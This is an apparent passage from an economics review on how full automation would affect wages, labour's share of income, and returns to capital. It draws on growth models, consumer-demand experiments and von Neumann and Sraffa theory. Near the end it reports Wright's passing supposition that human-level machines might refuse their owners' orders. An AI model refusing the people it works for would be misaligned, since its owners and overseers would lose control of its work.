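Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues (2015), in *Robots Are Us*, reach a similar result with software that lasts. Their economy produces corn, which takes equipment and computer code, and prayer, which takes people. At first code is useless after one generation, so firms must keep hiring programmers to rewrite it. Then 70 percent of it starts to survive into the next generation. Demand for programmers rises for a while, and wages rise by 7.6 percent. But as code accumulates, new programmers have to compete with code written by earlier generations. In the long run wages are 24.8 percent lower than at the start, and labour's share of income falls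 from 75.0 to 57.5 percent. National income rises by 7.8 percent at its peak but ends up 4.2 percent below its starting level, because young people earn and save less and put some of their savings into old code instead of new equipment.

The young save 20 percent of their income in that simulation. When Benzell and colleagues raise the figure to 85 percent, later generations are better off than before the change. Their wages are still 2.2 percent lower, but their savings earn much more. The decline also depends on each generation saving only for itself. If parents saved for their descendants, higher interest rates would lead them to save more and the shortage of equipment would not last. Benzell and colleagues consider the evidence that parents don't save this way very strong.

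Both models describe partial automation, since production still requires skilled people in one and prayer still requires people in the other. They are better evidence of what could go wrong during the transition to full automation than of what wages would be afterward.

### When better technology must raise wages

In *Robot Arithmetic*, Caselli and Manning (2017) reach a much more hopeful conclusion. They compare economies with different technology, assuming constant returns to scale, perfect competition and a constant interest rate. Under those conditions, better technology must raise the wage of at least one type of worker. It raises the average wage if machines and other investment goods do not become more expensive relative to consumer goods, and in most data they become cheaper. If people can also move freely between occupations, all workers' wages rise together. If they can't, the workers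 who gain might be a very small group, according to slides on these results in the Bank of England's *The Labour Market Impact*.

The reasoning is simple when there is one kind of good and one kind of worker. Wages are whatever remains of output after the owners of capital have received interest and the cost of wear:

total wages = output − (interest rate + rate of wear) × capital

Suppose output is 100, capital is 300, and interest and wear together come to 10 percent of capital. Capital costs 30, and workers get the remaining 70. If a better technology raises output to 110 with the same capital and interest rate, capital still costs 30, so workers get 80. Firms may then buy more capital, but each new machine earns only what it adds to output, so buying it doesn't reduce workers' pay.

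But if the new technology raises interest and wear to 14 percent, capital costs 42 and workers get only 68. Caselli and Manning acknowledge that a rising interest rate can lower wages. Wages can also fall if firms face less competition and raise their mark-ups, or if making robots requires a scarce input, such as a rare earth, whose owners might collect the gains instead of workers.

This explains much of the disagreement with the gloomier models. The return on saving roughly quadruples in Sachs and Kotlikoff's example, and the interest rate more than doubles in the main simulation of Benzell and colleagues. A constant interest rate is also hard to reconcile with full automation. In the two-task economy, the rent on a unit of computing rises fivefold when computers become able to deliver, just as the wage falls from 5 to 1. Once machines can do everything, adding more of them does not bring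 their return back down.

### Machine workers and the cost of a copy

Wages could fall much further if machines became cheap to copy. *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (Hanson 2001) models computers that are expensive at first and do only the few jobs where they have a strong advantage over people. They make the remaining human work more valuable, so wages rise. Once computers take over most jobs, wages can fall as fast as the price of computers. If that price halved every two years, a wage of 100 would fall to about 3 after ten years. Meanwhile, the economy could easily grow ten or more times as fast as before, according to Hanson's 1998 summary of an earlier version of the paper.

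The same logic applies to any worker that an owner can copy. As long as a machine worker earns more than it costs to build and run, its owner can profit by making another. The extra copies lower the price of the work until it just covers that cost. A person doing the same job cannot charge more than the machine, even if that is too little to buy food.

In Restrepo's model the wage stops falling because each unit of computing adds at least A to output, however many units there are. This holds only if no other input becomes scarce. If computing grows faster than another input that production needs, each extra unit adds less, and the value of the computing that a worker saves keeps shrinking.

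People could earn low wages without being poor. In *What the Future Holds*, the economist Bryan Caplan reports that Hanson expects both human and robot wages to fall to subsistence, while humans continue to consume well above that level. Property or transfers would have to cover the difference.

### What comparative advantage guarantees

A common argument against this pessimism is that people will always have a comparative advantage in something. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin discuss this argument using an analogy between humans and ants. Even a being far superior to humans might find it worthwhile to trade with us, because its time would have other uses.

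Suppose that in an hour a machine can bake 100 loaves or make 20 deliveries, while a person can bake 1 loaf or make 2 deliveries. The machine is better at both, but in the time it takes to make one delivery, it could bake 5 loaves. Its owner therefore gains by paying a person anything less than 5 loaves to make the delivery instead. If there are so many deliveries that machines must make some of them too, competition sets the price at 5 loaves per delivery. The person then earns 10 loaves an hour, ten times what they could bake in that time.

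These are the best terms the person could get. In an earlier draft, Restrepo compares the machines to a very large country trading with a small one. The large country makes both goods and sets the prices, and the small one specialises. But at these prices the person can earn no more than the value of the machine time they save. Comparative advantage and Restrepo's limit on wages are therefore the same idea.

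Now suppose the machine can make 2,000 deliveries an hour. In the time it takes to make one, it could bake a twentieth of a loaf, so a person who makes two deliveries an hour earns a tenth of a loaf. The person does better to go back to baking, at 1 loaf an hour. Trade still leaves nobody worse off than they would be on their own, as comparative advantage implies, but the person's wage has fallen by 90 percent, from 10 loaves an hour to 1.

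Even that single loaf requires an oven, flour and somewhere to bake. A machine could make far more bread with the same oven, so the machine's owner can afford to pay far more rent for it. If renting the oven for an hour costs more than a loaf, a person who has to rent one earns nothing by baking. A person who owns an oven would earn more by renting it out, and would then live on the income from property.

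## Whether demand for human service could keep wages a large share of income

A baker competes with machines because a loaf is worth the same whoever bakes it, but a singer may not if the audience came to hear a person. A machine can copy the singing, but it cannot be the person the audience is paying to hear, so the cost of computing does not limit the singer's wage. If people spent most of their income on human-intrinsic goods, which are valued because a person provides them, most income would be wages, even with machines doing everything else.

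Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay by Philip Trammell, gives a simple model of how demand for human service could keep wages a large share of income, then argues that it probably won't. The essay is about labour's share of income, not the level of wages.

### How plenty can raise the labour share

Trammell imagines consumers who buy only two things: K units of goods that machines produce alone, and L units of service that people provide alone. The consumers' well-being, or utility, is

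u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

The first part approaches 10 as K grows and the second approaches 1 as L grows, so these consumers would lose at most a small part of their well-being if they had no human service at all.

Market prices are proportional to marginal utility, the extra utility from one more unit. Otherwise consumers could gain by buying less of one thing and more of the other. Here the marginal utility is 10e^(−K) for machine goods and e^(−L) for human service. The next table keeps L at 1, because only the number of machines grows, and measures prices in units of human service.

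| Machine goods (K) | Price of one machine good | Total spending on machine goods | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 24.6 | 2.46 | 29% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 9% |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.92 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 99% |

Between the last two rows, the quantity of machine goods doubles but their price falls by more than 99 percent, so consumers spend almost nothing on them. Machine goods lose share whenever doubling their quantity cuts their price by more than half. That eventually happens whenever there is a ceiling on the utility people can get from what machines make.

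The labour share falls from 29 to 9 percent before it recovers, so a falling labour share in the early decades of automation would not refute this argument.

Human service is also a luxury in this example, meaning that richer people spend a larger fraction of their budgets on it. At the prices in the third row, someone with less than about 38 percent of the average budget buys no human service. The average person spends about half of their budget on it, and the very rich spend about five sixths.

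### Why most growth models miss this

Most models of automation have a single good, output, which people can either consume or turn into new machines one for one, so a concert and a robot count as the same good. In such a model, labour can keep its share of income only if people remain necessary for producing all output, including robots, which is implausible once machines can do any physical or mental work. Trammell adds that needing people to build robots could even lower the labour share in his example, because robots would multiply too slowly to become cheap.

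He prefers to give machines an equation of their own. If a fraction s of the machines build more machines, each producing A new ones a year, and a fraction δ wear out, then

yearly growth in machines = sAK − δK

consumption = u((1 − s)K, L)

The stock of machines can now grow without limit, while concerts still need human singers. As in any AK economy, each machine can build as many new machines as before, but its output buys less and less human service.

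Economists also commonly assume that preferences are homothetic, meaning that people divide their budgets in the same proportions however rich they are. They like this simplification because it lets them add up many goods and consumers into one total. But it rules out luxuries, and so rules out any tendency for growth to shift spending towards human service.

### The relational sector

Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, is more hopeful about human work. He expects spending to move into what he calls the relational sector, where a person's involvement is part of what the buyer values. He includes teachers, nurses, therapists, childcare workers and clergy as well as artists. Machines may do most of the tasks in a relational job. In the interview with Patel, he describes a doctor whose paperwork is done by machines but whose patients would still pay more to hear a diagnosis from a person.

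When automation makes ordinary goods cheaper, people have more to spend on other things. If they want relational services more as they get richer, spending shifts towards those services, and Baumol's cost disease enlarges the shift because those services stay expensive. Imas builds on *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects* (Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, 2021), which models the historical move from farming to manufacturing to services and, by his account, finds that rising incomes explain most of it. In that model, the effect of income on what people buy does not fade as incomes rise.

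Imas argues that people would keep wanting more human services even after they have enough of other things. Part of what they want is to have something others can't, and this desire is hard to satisfy because it depends on comparison. In experiments he ran with Kristof Madarasz, people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product after learning that a random group couldn't get it. The participants were anonymous, so they were not showing off.

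With Graelin Mandel, Imas then tested whether AI weakens this effect. Participants bid real money for an art print. Different groups were told that a person or an AI had made it, and that it was either the only copy or, as Imas recalls in the interview, one of 500. Being the only copy added 44 percent to the value of a human-made print but only 21 percent to the value of an AI-made one. In the interview, Imas says the number of copies made no difference for the AI print, which is a stronger claim than the figures in his essay. His explanation for the smaller effect is that buyers assume an AI could always make another.

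This is good evidence that a human maker can add value, at least for art. It is weaker evidence about the labour share, because a premium on one print doesn't show whether people would spend a growing part of their income on human work. Exclusivity also doesn't require a human maker. Participants in the first set of experiments paid to be among the few who could have the product, and a private beach or a patented machine-made drug could offer that exclusivity too.

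Other experiments find that people's opinions about AI work don't always affect what they pay. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson gave 654 people the beginning of a short story, labelled as written by either a human or an AI. Readers rated the story lower when the label said AI, but they were willing to pay and work just as much to finish it. Bowdoin College's *Do We Care if Creative Work Is AI-Generated?* (2025) reports that 40 percent of them nevertheless said they would pay less for an AI-generated story.

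Buyers may also be unable to tell whether a human made what they are buying. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) analyses 542,208 guesses by 11,123 people about whether pictures came from a human or an AI. People tended to prefer pictures they believed to be human-made, yet the two pictures they most often named as their favourite were made by an AI. If the premium depends on belief, human artists can collect it only if buyers can check who made the work. This is less of a problem for nurses, because patients can see who is caring for them, at least until robots look human.

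### What else could take the spending

Trammell's first objection is that human service is only one of many scarce things. Minerals, natural beaches, historical artefacts and cleared flight paths for private jets may also stay scarce as machine goods become plentiful. Patented goods and new inventions that nobody can yet mass-produce may too. Any of these could in principle absorb the money that people stop spending on ordinary machine goods. Neither these goods nor human performance is close to dominating the economy today. Mining makes up 1.2 percent of American GDP, and wages in arts, entertainment and recreation make up less than 0.6 percent.

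Imas thinks performers are the wrong example and counts nearly 50 million American workers in sectors he considers relational. But many of those people have their jobs because no machine can yet teach a class or lift a patient as well as they can. Trammell thinks this is the main reason work such as nursing and teaching has kept its value. The two economists' main factual disagreement is over how much of that work would remain valuable if a robot could do it equally well, and a count of today's jobs can't settle it.

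Other machine products might keep their value because people use them to compete. If two companies in a lawsuit both double their spending on AI lawyers, neither gains an advantage, but either would be at a disadvantage if it cut back alone. In Trammell's central case, doubling the supply of these products halves their price, so total spending on them stays the same. This would keep labour's share below 100 percent without pushing it to zero. But military spending could take a growing share of income if the side with the most weapons nearly always wins a war, because one more weapon would then be worth as much in a huge arsenal as in a small one. Spending on lawsuits might instead take a shrinking share, if the evidence decides the case once both sides have spent enough.

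Some people may also never have enough of what machines can provide, such as extra years of life. One person who keeps accumulating wealth to buy more could eventually own most of the economy's wealth.

### The cost of an evening

Human services take up the buyer's time as well as money. A free concert still takes an evening, and most people would pay to avoid sitting through most films. As machine entertainment improves, people give up more by spending an evening on anything else. Trammell expects rich passengers who prefer a driverless Waymo taxi would refuse an Uber with a human driver even if the ride were free.

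He puts this into a formula in which L is the fraction of their time that people spend on human services and N is the quality of machine goods:

u = (1 − L) × N(1 − e^(−K)) + L

In this model, a person who moves all their time from machine goods to human services gains 1 unit of utility and loses N(1 − e^(−K)). If K is 5, people spend all their time on human services when N is 0.9 and none when N is 1.1. A modest improvement in machines can therefore eliminate demand for human service, however scarce that service is.

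The formula probably makes this change more abrupt than it would be in reality, because it assumes that the tenth hour of machine entertainment is as enjoyable as the first. People also have limited hours to spend on human services, but they can employ more than one worker in each hour. A rich family could eat a dinner cooked by six chefs in the time it takes to eat one cooked by a robot. A doctor can also take no longer than a screen to explain a test result. Trammell's argument is strongest for entertainment, where the machine alternative may be a completely different experience.

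### New goods and the Mongolian economist

Trammell's most important objection is that machines will make new kinds of goods, not just more of the same ones. He imagines an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 who notices that horses, cheese and yurts are getting easier to produce, while a song takes as much work as ever. The economist reasons that people will eventually have all the horses they want and will then spend nearly all their income on songs. A thousand years later, the share of income spent on singers is still close to zero, because people bought new goods such as cars and smartphones, which no number of horses could replace.

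Coca-Cola shows the same thing within one industry. Americans drink far more soda per person than they did a century ago, and the Coca-Cola Company can limit the supply of its original drink to the most profitable quantity, whereas workers can't control the total supply of labour. Yet the original drink's share of American soda sales has fallen from over 50 percent in 1940 to under 20 percent today, because rivals invented new drinks. If they had only made more 7Up, people would have tired of it and Coke would have gained share.

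To include new goods, Trammell lets the ceiling on utility from machine goods, N, rise over time:

u = N(1 − e^(−K/N)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Suppose that K and N are both 10 and L is 1, which gives a labour share of 9 percent. Machine production then grows tenfold, raising K to 100. If nobody invents new goods, N stays at 10 and the labour share rises to 99 percent. If new goods raise N to 100, the labour share falls to 1 percent.

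Labour's share can fall even if the ceiling rises more slowly than production. If machine production grows a hundredfold, from 10 to 1,000, an eighteenfold rise in N keeps the labour share at 9 percent, and any larger rise reduces it. That is still a large increase, and nobody can measure N directly. Trammell bases his confidence on history and on the fact that AI could do the inventing, but he grants that he may be wrong. People spend more in total to watch humans play chess than to watch bots, and perhaps no invention, at any price, would be more fun to watch than Lionel Messi.

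Imas reads the history differently. Factory-made shirts and chairs displaced artisans when most households were poor and valued a much cheaper shirt more than a tailor's attention. Once everyone can afford plenty of shirts, he suggests, tailors may do better. He adds that billionaires already buy handmade clothes and hand-prepared food. In a comment on the essay, Trammell replies that the spending of today's rich shows only how people spend more money on the goods that exist today. The spending of someone with 40 times the average income in medieval England would have been a poor guide to how an ordinary American spends $40,000 now.

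### What happened in the United States

*The Race Between Preferences and Technology* (Hubmer, 2023) tests part of this argument on American data. It combines a survey of household spending with tables of what industries buy from each other to estimate how much of the price of each good goes to workers anywhere in its supply chain.

Richer households spend a larger share of their budgets on labour-intensive goods and services. In the 2018 version of Hubmer's paper, the labour share of what a household buys is 6 to 8 percentage points higher at the 90th percentile of income than at the 10th. According to estimates in Hubmer's online supplement, this is because spending on labour-intensive items grows faster as households spend more. Workers receive about 79 percent of what households spend on education, and when a household's total spending rises by 10 percent, its spending on education rises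 by about 14 percent. Workers receive only 17 percent of what households spend on housing, and the same increase in total spending raises housing spending by about 5 percent.

Growth should therefore have raised the labour share, yet it fell.

| Change in the labour share, percentage points | From shifts in spending between goods | From changes within each good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–1982 (Hubmer's model) | +3.3 | −3.5 | −0.2 |
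| 1982–2012 (data) | +2.1 | −9.9 | −7.8 |

Before about 1980, the two effects nearly cancelled out. The price of equipment relative to consumer goods then began to fall faster, by about 6 percent a year instead of 3, and firms replaced workers with equipment. Hubmer's preferred estimate of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 1.35, which is higher than the evidence Trammell and Korinek cite suggests. One reason may be that he looks at the whole supply chain, so he also counts cases in which a firm replaces its own workers by buying parts from a supplier that uses more machines.

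Trammell sees this as support for his view. Each of Hubmer's 362 goods is a changing collection of products, and the new ones have tended to need less labour than the old. Hubmer attributes the fall to cheaper equipment, and the two explanations are hard to separate in his data. Imas concludes instead that spending can keep moving towards labour-intensive goods even while labour's total share falls. He predicts only that the relational sector will remain a substantial part of the economy, not that labour's total share will hold up.

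Neither can rely heavily on Hubmer's luxury result, because a good can be labour-intensive without being human-intrinsic. Construction is a luxury in his estimates, and workers receive about 75 percent of what people spend on it, but few buyers would care if robots did the building. Under full automation, that money would go to the robots' owners.

### What measurements would settle it

Imas wants researchers to measure what people would pay to keep a person involved in each kind of service. In a conjoint study, for example, participants choose between versions of a medical appointment that differ in price, waiting time and whether a person delivers the diagnosis. Researchers can infer from these choices how much participants value having a person do it. Real payments are better evidence than hypothetical ones, because people who say they would pay less for AI work don't always do so. In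 *Valuing AI Art*, Heinrich and colleagues (2026) registered an experiment that auctions artworks and mugs with poems on them, in which only some bidders learn whether a human or an AI created the artwork or poem.

The size of the premium matters less than how it changes with income. Suppose a household spends 10 percent of its budget on human-intrinsic goods, and its income then grows tenfold. If each 1 percent rise in income raises this spending by 1.2 percent, its share of the budget grows to 16 percent. If spending rises by only 0.8 percent, the share shrinks to 6 percent. An experiment to measure this would therefore need to include very rich participants, or give ordinary ones enough money to change how they live.

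Even a perfect experiment of this kind would leave out goods that don't exist yet. To test Trammell's argument, economists would need to track spending over time and see whether machine products lose value faster than their quantity grows. Computing has followed this pattern for decades. Patel cites Chad Jones's finding that computing takes a shrinking share of the economy despite an enormous increase in the number of transistors. But Patel also says that an H100, a chip used for AI, costs more to rent now than it did three years ago, although much better chips have appeared since. Imas and Trammell both think the likely reason is new uses. If spending on computing keeps growing faster than the economy even as chips become far more plentiful, satiation is not close, and human service is unlikely to dominate the economy by default.

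## What the owners of machines would earn

If competition can push a person's wage down to the cost of the machine that could replace them, it should also be able to push the machine's earnings down to its cost as more copies are made. The owner would then seem to make no profit.

The cost of a robot includes a return on the resources tied up in it. Competition removes only pure profit, the revenue left after covering all costs, so capital still earns a return as long as machines can produce more machines than they use up.

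### An economy of robots and steel

A hypothetical economy has no workers and produces only robots and steel. Making a robot takes a year and uses up 0.3 robot and 4 units of steel. Making a unit of steel takes a year and uses up 0.1 robot. Nothing lasts longer than a year, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

Making a robot therefore uses up 0.7 of a robot, 0.3 directly and 0.4 through the steel. Because this is less than 1, the stock of robots can grow. If making a unit of steel used up 0.2 of a robot instead, making each robot would use up 1.1 robots, and the economy would shrink whatever its owners did.

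To find the fastest growth, let both stocks multiply by G every year. For each robot at the start of the year there must be G robots at the end, and making them takes 0.3G robots and 4G units of steel. The economy must therefore start the year with 4G units of steel per robot. It must end the year with G times as much, or 4G², and making that steel takes 0.4G² robots. The two uses together take up the one robot available:

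0.3G + 0.4G² = 1

The solution is G = 1.25, so the economy can grow by 25 percent a year. It produces 4 × 1.25 = 5 units of steel for every robot.

| | Robots used | Steel used | Output after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot plants | 37.5 | 500 | 125 robots |
| Steel mills | 62.5 | 0 | 625 units of steel |
| Total | 100 | 500 | 25 percent more of both |

How the owners share this growth depends on prices. The next table shows what each industry earns on its inputs as the price of a robot, measured in steel, changes.

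| Price of a robot | Return on making robots | Return on making steel |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7 | 0% | 75% |
| 7 | 15% | 43% |
| 8 | 25% | 25% |
| 9 | 34% | 11% |
| 10 | 43% | 0% |

No price brings both returns to zero. If robot makers undercut each other until a robot sells for 7 units of steel, steelmaking earns a much higher return, so owners move their capital into it and the price of robots rises again. Capital stops moving between the industries only at a price of 8 units, where both return 25 percent. The inputs for a robot are then worth 0.3 × 8 + 4 = 6.4 units of steel, and 6.4 × 1.25 = 8. Someone who owned the inputs would gain 1.6 units by making a robot, but someone who borrowed the 6.4 units at 25 percent interest would owe that 1.6 in interest and make no pure profit.

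So far the owners have reinvested everything. If they consume part of their income, the interest rate stays at 25 percent, because the technology and the prices have not changed, but growth slows down. *Von Neumann System*, an article on HET Website's *Von Neumann System* pages about the history of economic thought, gives the rule

r = g / (1 − c)

where r is the interest rate, g is the growth rate and c is the fraction of their income that owners consume. Suppose they consume half of it, all in the form of steel goods. The economy then produces 5.9 units of steel per robot, of which 4.5 go into new robots and 1.4 go to the owners, and growth is 12.5 percent. If they consume all their income, the economy produces 7 units of steel per robot and does not grow at all. The owners still earn 25 percent a year, forever.

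### Von Neumann's growth model

The mathematician John von Neumann showed that this result does not depend on having just two goods. He presented his model in 1932 and published it in German in 1937. It appeared in English as *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (von Neumann, reprinted 1971). In the model, goods are made mainly from each other, often in circles, and there may be more production processes than goods. An economist therefore cannot find the prices by matching equations to unknowns, and must first work out which processes firms would use.

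Von Neumann assumed that doubling all the inputs of a process doubles its outputs, that natural resources are free and unlimited, and that owners reinvest everything they earn. Workers, if there are any, appear in the model only as the food and other goods they need to live. The model represents the use of a durable machine as a process that takes in a new machine and produces both its product and a machine that is one year older.

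Von Neumann added two rules about markets. Nobody uses a process that returns less than the going interest rate, and a good that the economy produces in excess has a price of zero. Economists had usually treated the question of which goods are free separately from questions of price, and Champernowne (1971), in *A Note on J. von Neumann's Article*, praised him for settling them together.

Von Neumann proved that two problems have the same answer. The first is to find the mix of processes that lets every good grow as fast as possible. The second is to find prices that make the highest return on any process as low as possible. In the table above, the lowest such return is 25 percent, because at any price other than 8 one of the two industries earns more. The highest possible growth rate therefore equals the lowest interest rate at which nobody can make a pure profit. As HET Website explains,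 the solution is a saddlepoint, like a mountain pass that is the highest point on the way through and the lowest point on the ridge.

Von Neumann's original proof required every good to take part in every process, as an input or an output. Kemeny, Morgenstern and Thompson relaxed this requirement in 1956, but some economies then have more than one possible balanced growth rate. *Economic Expansion and the Interest Rate in Generalized von Neumann Models* (Morishima, 1960) drops the assumption that nobody consumes. Consumption in its model depends on prices, wages and the interest rate, and balanced growth is still possible.

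The model leaves out scarce land and new inventions. It also has no separate consumers, as Peskin (2019) points out in *Notes on Economic Growth and Price Equilibrium*, so it cannot show whether such an economy would need human buyers. The proof shows that a balanced path exists, but not that an economy would reach it.

That gap matters even with two goods. If the economy starts with 100 robots and 520 units of steel, instead of 500, and the owners use everything each year, steel per robot falls from 5.2 to 4.7, rises to 5.5, falls to 4.2, and swings more widely every year until the plan breaks down. Owners who looked ahead would leave the extra 20 units idle. In this sense, the balanced path is stable only if somebody plans for it or if prices have the same effect.

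Georg von Charasoff, a mathematician from Tiflis, had found the link between growth and interest in 1910 by working backwards. A robot takes 4 units of steel for every 0.3 robot, or about 13 to 1. The inputs that went into those inputs have a ratio of about 2.4 to 1, and going further back the ratio is 7.3, then 3.9, then 5.8. It settles at 5, the proportion in which the economy grows fastest. Charasoff called this mixture the original capital. Kurz and Salvadori, two historians of economic thought, credit him with being perhaps the first to see clearly that its growth rate is also the general rate of profit. (He and the other economists of the time used "profit" for the whole return on capital, and so does the account of their dispute below.)

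### The highest return that technology allows

In Ricardo's theory of profit, owners' returns would be nearly unlimited if they no longer had to pay wages, because he often treated capital as if it consisted only of wages paid in advance. An owner who advances 50 in wages and sells the product for 100 makes 100 percent. If wages fall to 25, the return is 300 percent, and as wages approach zero, it grows without limit.

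The Cambridge economist Piero Sraffa rejected this view because, however far back one traces the production of steel or robots, one never reaches a point where people worked with their bare hands. Some capital always remains, so the maximum rate of profit is finite even when wages are zero. In *Sraffa on von Bortkiewicz*, Gehrke and Kurz (2006) found from Sraffa's unpublished notes that he credited Marx with this discovery.

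In his own version, Sraffa paid wages at the end of the year and measured them in a special mixture of goods, one that contains the goods in the same proportions as the inputs that produce it. In the economy above, this is one robot with five units of steel. The rate of profit then follows a straight line:

r = R(1 − w)

R is the maximum rate of profit, and w is the share of the net product that goes to wages. If producing robots and steel also required human operators, who received 60 percent of the net product, the owners' rate of profit would be 10 percent instead of 25 percent.

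Under full automation, the return would be the maximum for the new technology rather than the maximum on this line. Sraffa's workers still work when their wage reaches zero, whereas an automated economy has to build machines to replace them, and those machines use up additional robots and steel. The new maximum could be higher or lower than the old one, but it would be finite.

### Whether profit needs workers

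Marx would have denied that an economy without workers could give its owners any profit. In his theory, machines and materials only pass on the value they already contain. Only labour adds new value, and profit comes from the difference between what workers add and what they receive.

Suppose an owner spends 80 on machinery and materials and 20 on wages, and the workers add 40 of new value. The surplus is 20, which is a 20 percent rate of profit on the 100 spent. If the owner instead spends 95 on machinery and materials and 5 on wages, and the workers still add twice their wages, the rate falls to 5 percent, and with no workers it falls to zero.

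Around 1900 the Russian economist Vladimir Dmitriev imagined an economy in which machines do everything. According to HET Website's *Vladimir Karpovich Dmitriev* page, he tried to combine the labour theory of value with the theory of marginal utility, and Sraffa's work later brought him back to attention. Dmitriev usually assumed that production could be traced back to goods made by labour alone, but he dropped that assumption in this example. Mori (2010), in *Charasoff and Dmitriev*, reports that he concluded there could still be a profit.

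The robots and steel show why. Nobody works, yet the owners earn 25 percent. A calculation in labour values cannot even begin: a robot contains only 0.7 of the labour in a robot, which is possible only if the amount is zero. Both the surplus and the capital are then worth nothing in Marx's units, and his rate of profit is zero divided by zero. (While old machines built by people are still in use, the capital has some value and the formula does give a rate of zero.)

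Mikhail Tugan-Baranowsky told a similar story at about the same time. In it, machines replace every worker but one, who tends all of them, and the owners go on accumulating capital and consuming as before. He also argued that Marx had calculated the wrong rate of profit. Owners pay market prices for machines, and a rate based on those prices can differ from one based on the labour in the machines. Gehrke and Kurz quote the economist Ladislaus von Bortkiewicz, who thought Tugan-Baranowsky "quite right against Marx" on this point. *Tugan Baranovsky on Marx and on Ethical Socialism* (Burlamaqui, 2025) also presents him as a forerunner of Sraffa's view that politics and institutions help determine how income is divided.

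Marx's method had a related fault. He first calculated the rate of profit from labour values and then used it to calculate prices. Kurz and Salvadori explain that this cannot work in general, because the value of the capital depends on prices, and prices depend on the rate of profit. Both have to be calculated together from the same equations, as the 25 percent and the price of 8 were above.

A theorem that Charasoff stated, and that economists rediscovered fifty years later, does support Marx's defenders. In an economy where every industry uses labour, profit is positive if and only if workers put in more hours than it takes to make the goods they consume. But the theorem does not show that labour is special, since one could equally say that profit is positive because a robot takes only 0.7 of a robot to make. Ian Wright, who defends Marx, concedes in *Why Machines Don't Create Value* (Wright,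 2021) that critics can calculate a surplus in oil, corn or energy in the same way.

Wright illustrates the difficulty with a taxi company. The driver sits in a box where passengers cannot see who is driving, and the company then replaces the driver with a robot that costs the same and drives the same way. The company's profit does not change. The usual Marxist replies are that workers can strike and that people built the robot. Wright rejects the first because machines can break down, and the second because people built the robot with the help of earlier machines.

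Wright's own reply is that Marx was explaining changes in profit rather than its level. People in any job can work harder or find better ways to work, which he thinks machines cannot do. When demand for food delivery appears, for example, human drivers notice it and start carrying meals between passengers, while the robots carry on as before.

This changes the question substantially, since an owner who earns 25 percent every year is doing well even if the figure never rises. It also fails under full automation, because the machines would then be looking for new business too. Wright accepts that future machines might do this and might create value, but he doubts that machines equal to us would take our orders. If they refused, the owners' income would be at risk for a reason unrelated to the labour theory of value.

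According to Keen (1993), in *Use-Value, Exchange Value, and the Demise of Marx's Labor Theory of Value*, the problems with that theory have divided students of Marx into those who think Marxism needs it and those who want to continue his analysis without it. For a fully automated economy, the second group has the better case. Marx's followers can still argue that the owners do nothing to deserve their 25 percent without relying on a theory of prices.

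### Interest rates when machines do all the work

The AK economy gives the same result in a single line. If a unit of capital produces A units of output a year and a fraction δ of it wears out, the interest rate is

r = A − δ

Nobody would lend at an interest rate below A − δ, because they could earn that much by building a machine instead, and nobody would borrow at a higher rate. In the economy of robots and steel, capital worth 1 produces output worth 1.25 and is used up in the process, so A is 1.25, δ is 1 and the interest rate is again 25 percent.

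Today, saving pushes interest rates down, but in an AK economy it does not. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel expect interest rates under full automation to be many times higher than 5 percent.

The rate of return depends on how quickly machines can reproduce themselves, which nobody knows. A machine that took four years to produce output worth its own cost, and lost a tenth of its value every year, would return 25 − 10 = 15 percent a year. With the numbers in Korinek and Suh's example, the interest rate is 50 − 10 = 40 percent.

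Growth then depends on how much the owners save, and this depends on how willing they are to wait. Trammell and Korinek use the standard rule for a saver who weighs consumption now against consumption later. Written as a growth rate, it is

growth of consumption = (r − ρ) / η

Here ρ measures impatience, and η measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. If η is 2, doubling someone's consumption makes one more unit worth a quarter as much to them. With an interest rate of 40 percent, impatience of 4 percent and an η of 2, consumption grows by 18 percent a year. If owners were more patient, they would save more and the economy would grow faster, but the interest rate would stay at 40 percent.

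A return of 40 percent is a return in goods that machines make, so owners gain less if they mainly want things that machines cannot make. Suppose capital earns 25 percent a year in steel, while steel loses a fifth of its value each year relative to concerts with human singers. An owner who gives up 100 concerts this year to invest can then buy 1.25 × 0.8 × 100 = 100 concerts next year, so the interest rate measured in concerts is zero.

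### Why existing machines can lose value

High returns on new investment do not protect existing owners from losses. Suppose someone finds a way to make a robot with 2.8 units of steel instead of 4, and everyone can use the method. The same equations then give an interest rate of 43 percent and a robot price of 7 units of steel. Robot owners lose an eighth of their wealth, measured in steel, as returns rise sharply.

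The two changes are closely connected. A robot can still make 10 units of steel in a year, but 10 units next year are worth 8 now at 25 percent interest and only 7 at 43 percent. Owners who keep the robot and make steel with it still get all 10 units, so the loss falls only on those who have to sell it today.

An asset that lasts longer can lose much more of its value when interest rates rise. A house that brings in 10,000 a year indefinitely is worth 200,000 at an interest rate of 5 percent, but only 40,000 at 25 percent, unless rents rise. Trammell and Patel think an ordinary house would do especially badly, because it isn't used to make computers, robots or energy. They expect company dividends to rise under full automation, but accept that share prices might fall.

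Equipment also becomes obsolete faster when technology improves quickly. A common rule of thumb used to be that capital loses 5 to 10 percent of its value a year, but Trammell and Patel cite an estimate of 30 percent for the graphics chips that run AI. At that rate, a chip is worth about a third of its original price after three years. To give its owner a 25 percent return, it has to earn 55 percent of its value every year.

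### Patents and market power

All of this assumes that anyone can use the best technology. If one firm holds a patent on the method that needs only 2.8 units of steel, and supplies only part of the market, its rivals keep using the old method and the price of a robot stays at 8. The firm's inputs are worth 0.3 × 8 + 2.8 = 5.2 units of steel. At 25 percent interest, it needs 6.5 to cover its costs, including the return on its capital, so selling the robot for 8 leaves 1.5 units of pure profit. When the patent runs out, rivals adopt the method, this profit disappears and the ordinary return rises to 43 percent for every owner of capital.

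Faster innovation creates more new methods to profit from, but each one goes out of date sooner. Trammell and Korinek point out that an innovator profits only while its method remains the best available. If improvements arrived faster and faster, that period would shrink towards zero, and firms would have little reason to pay for research. Some models therefore predict that automating research would not speed up growth at all.

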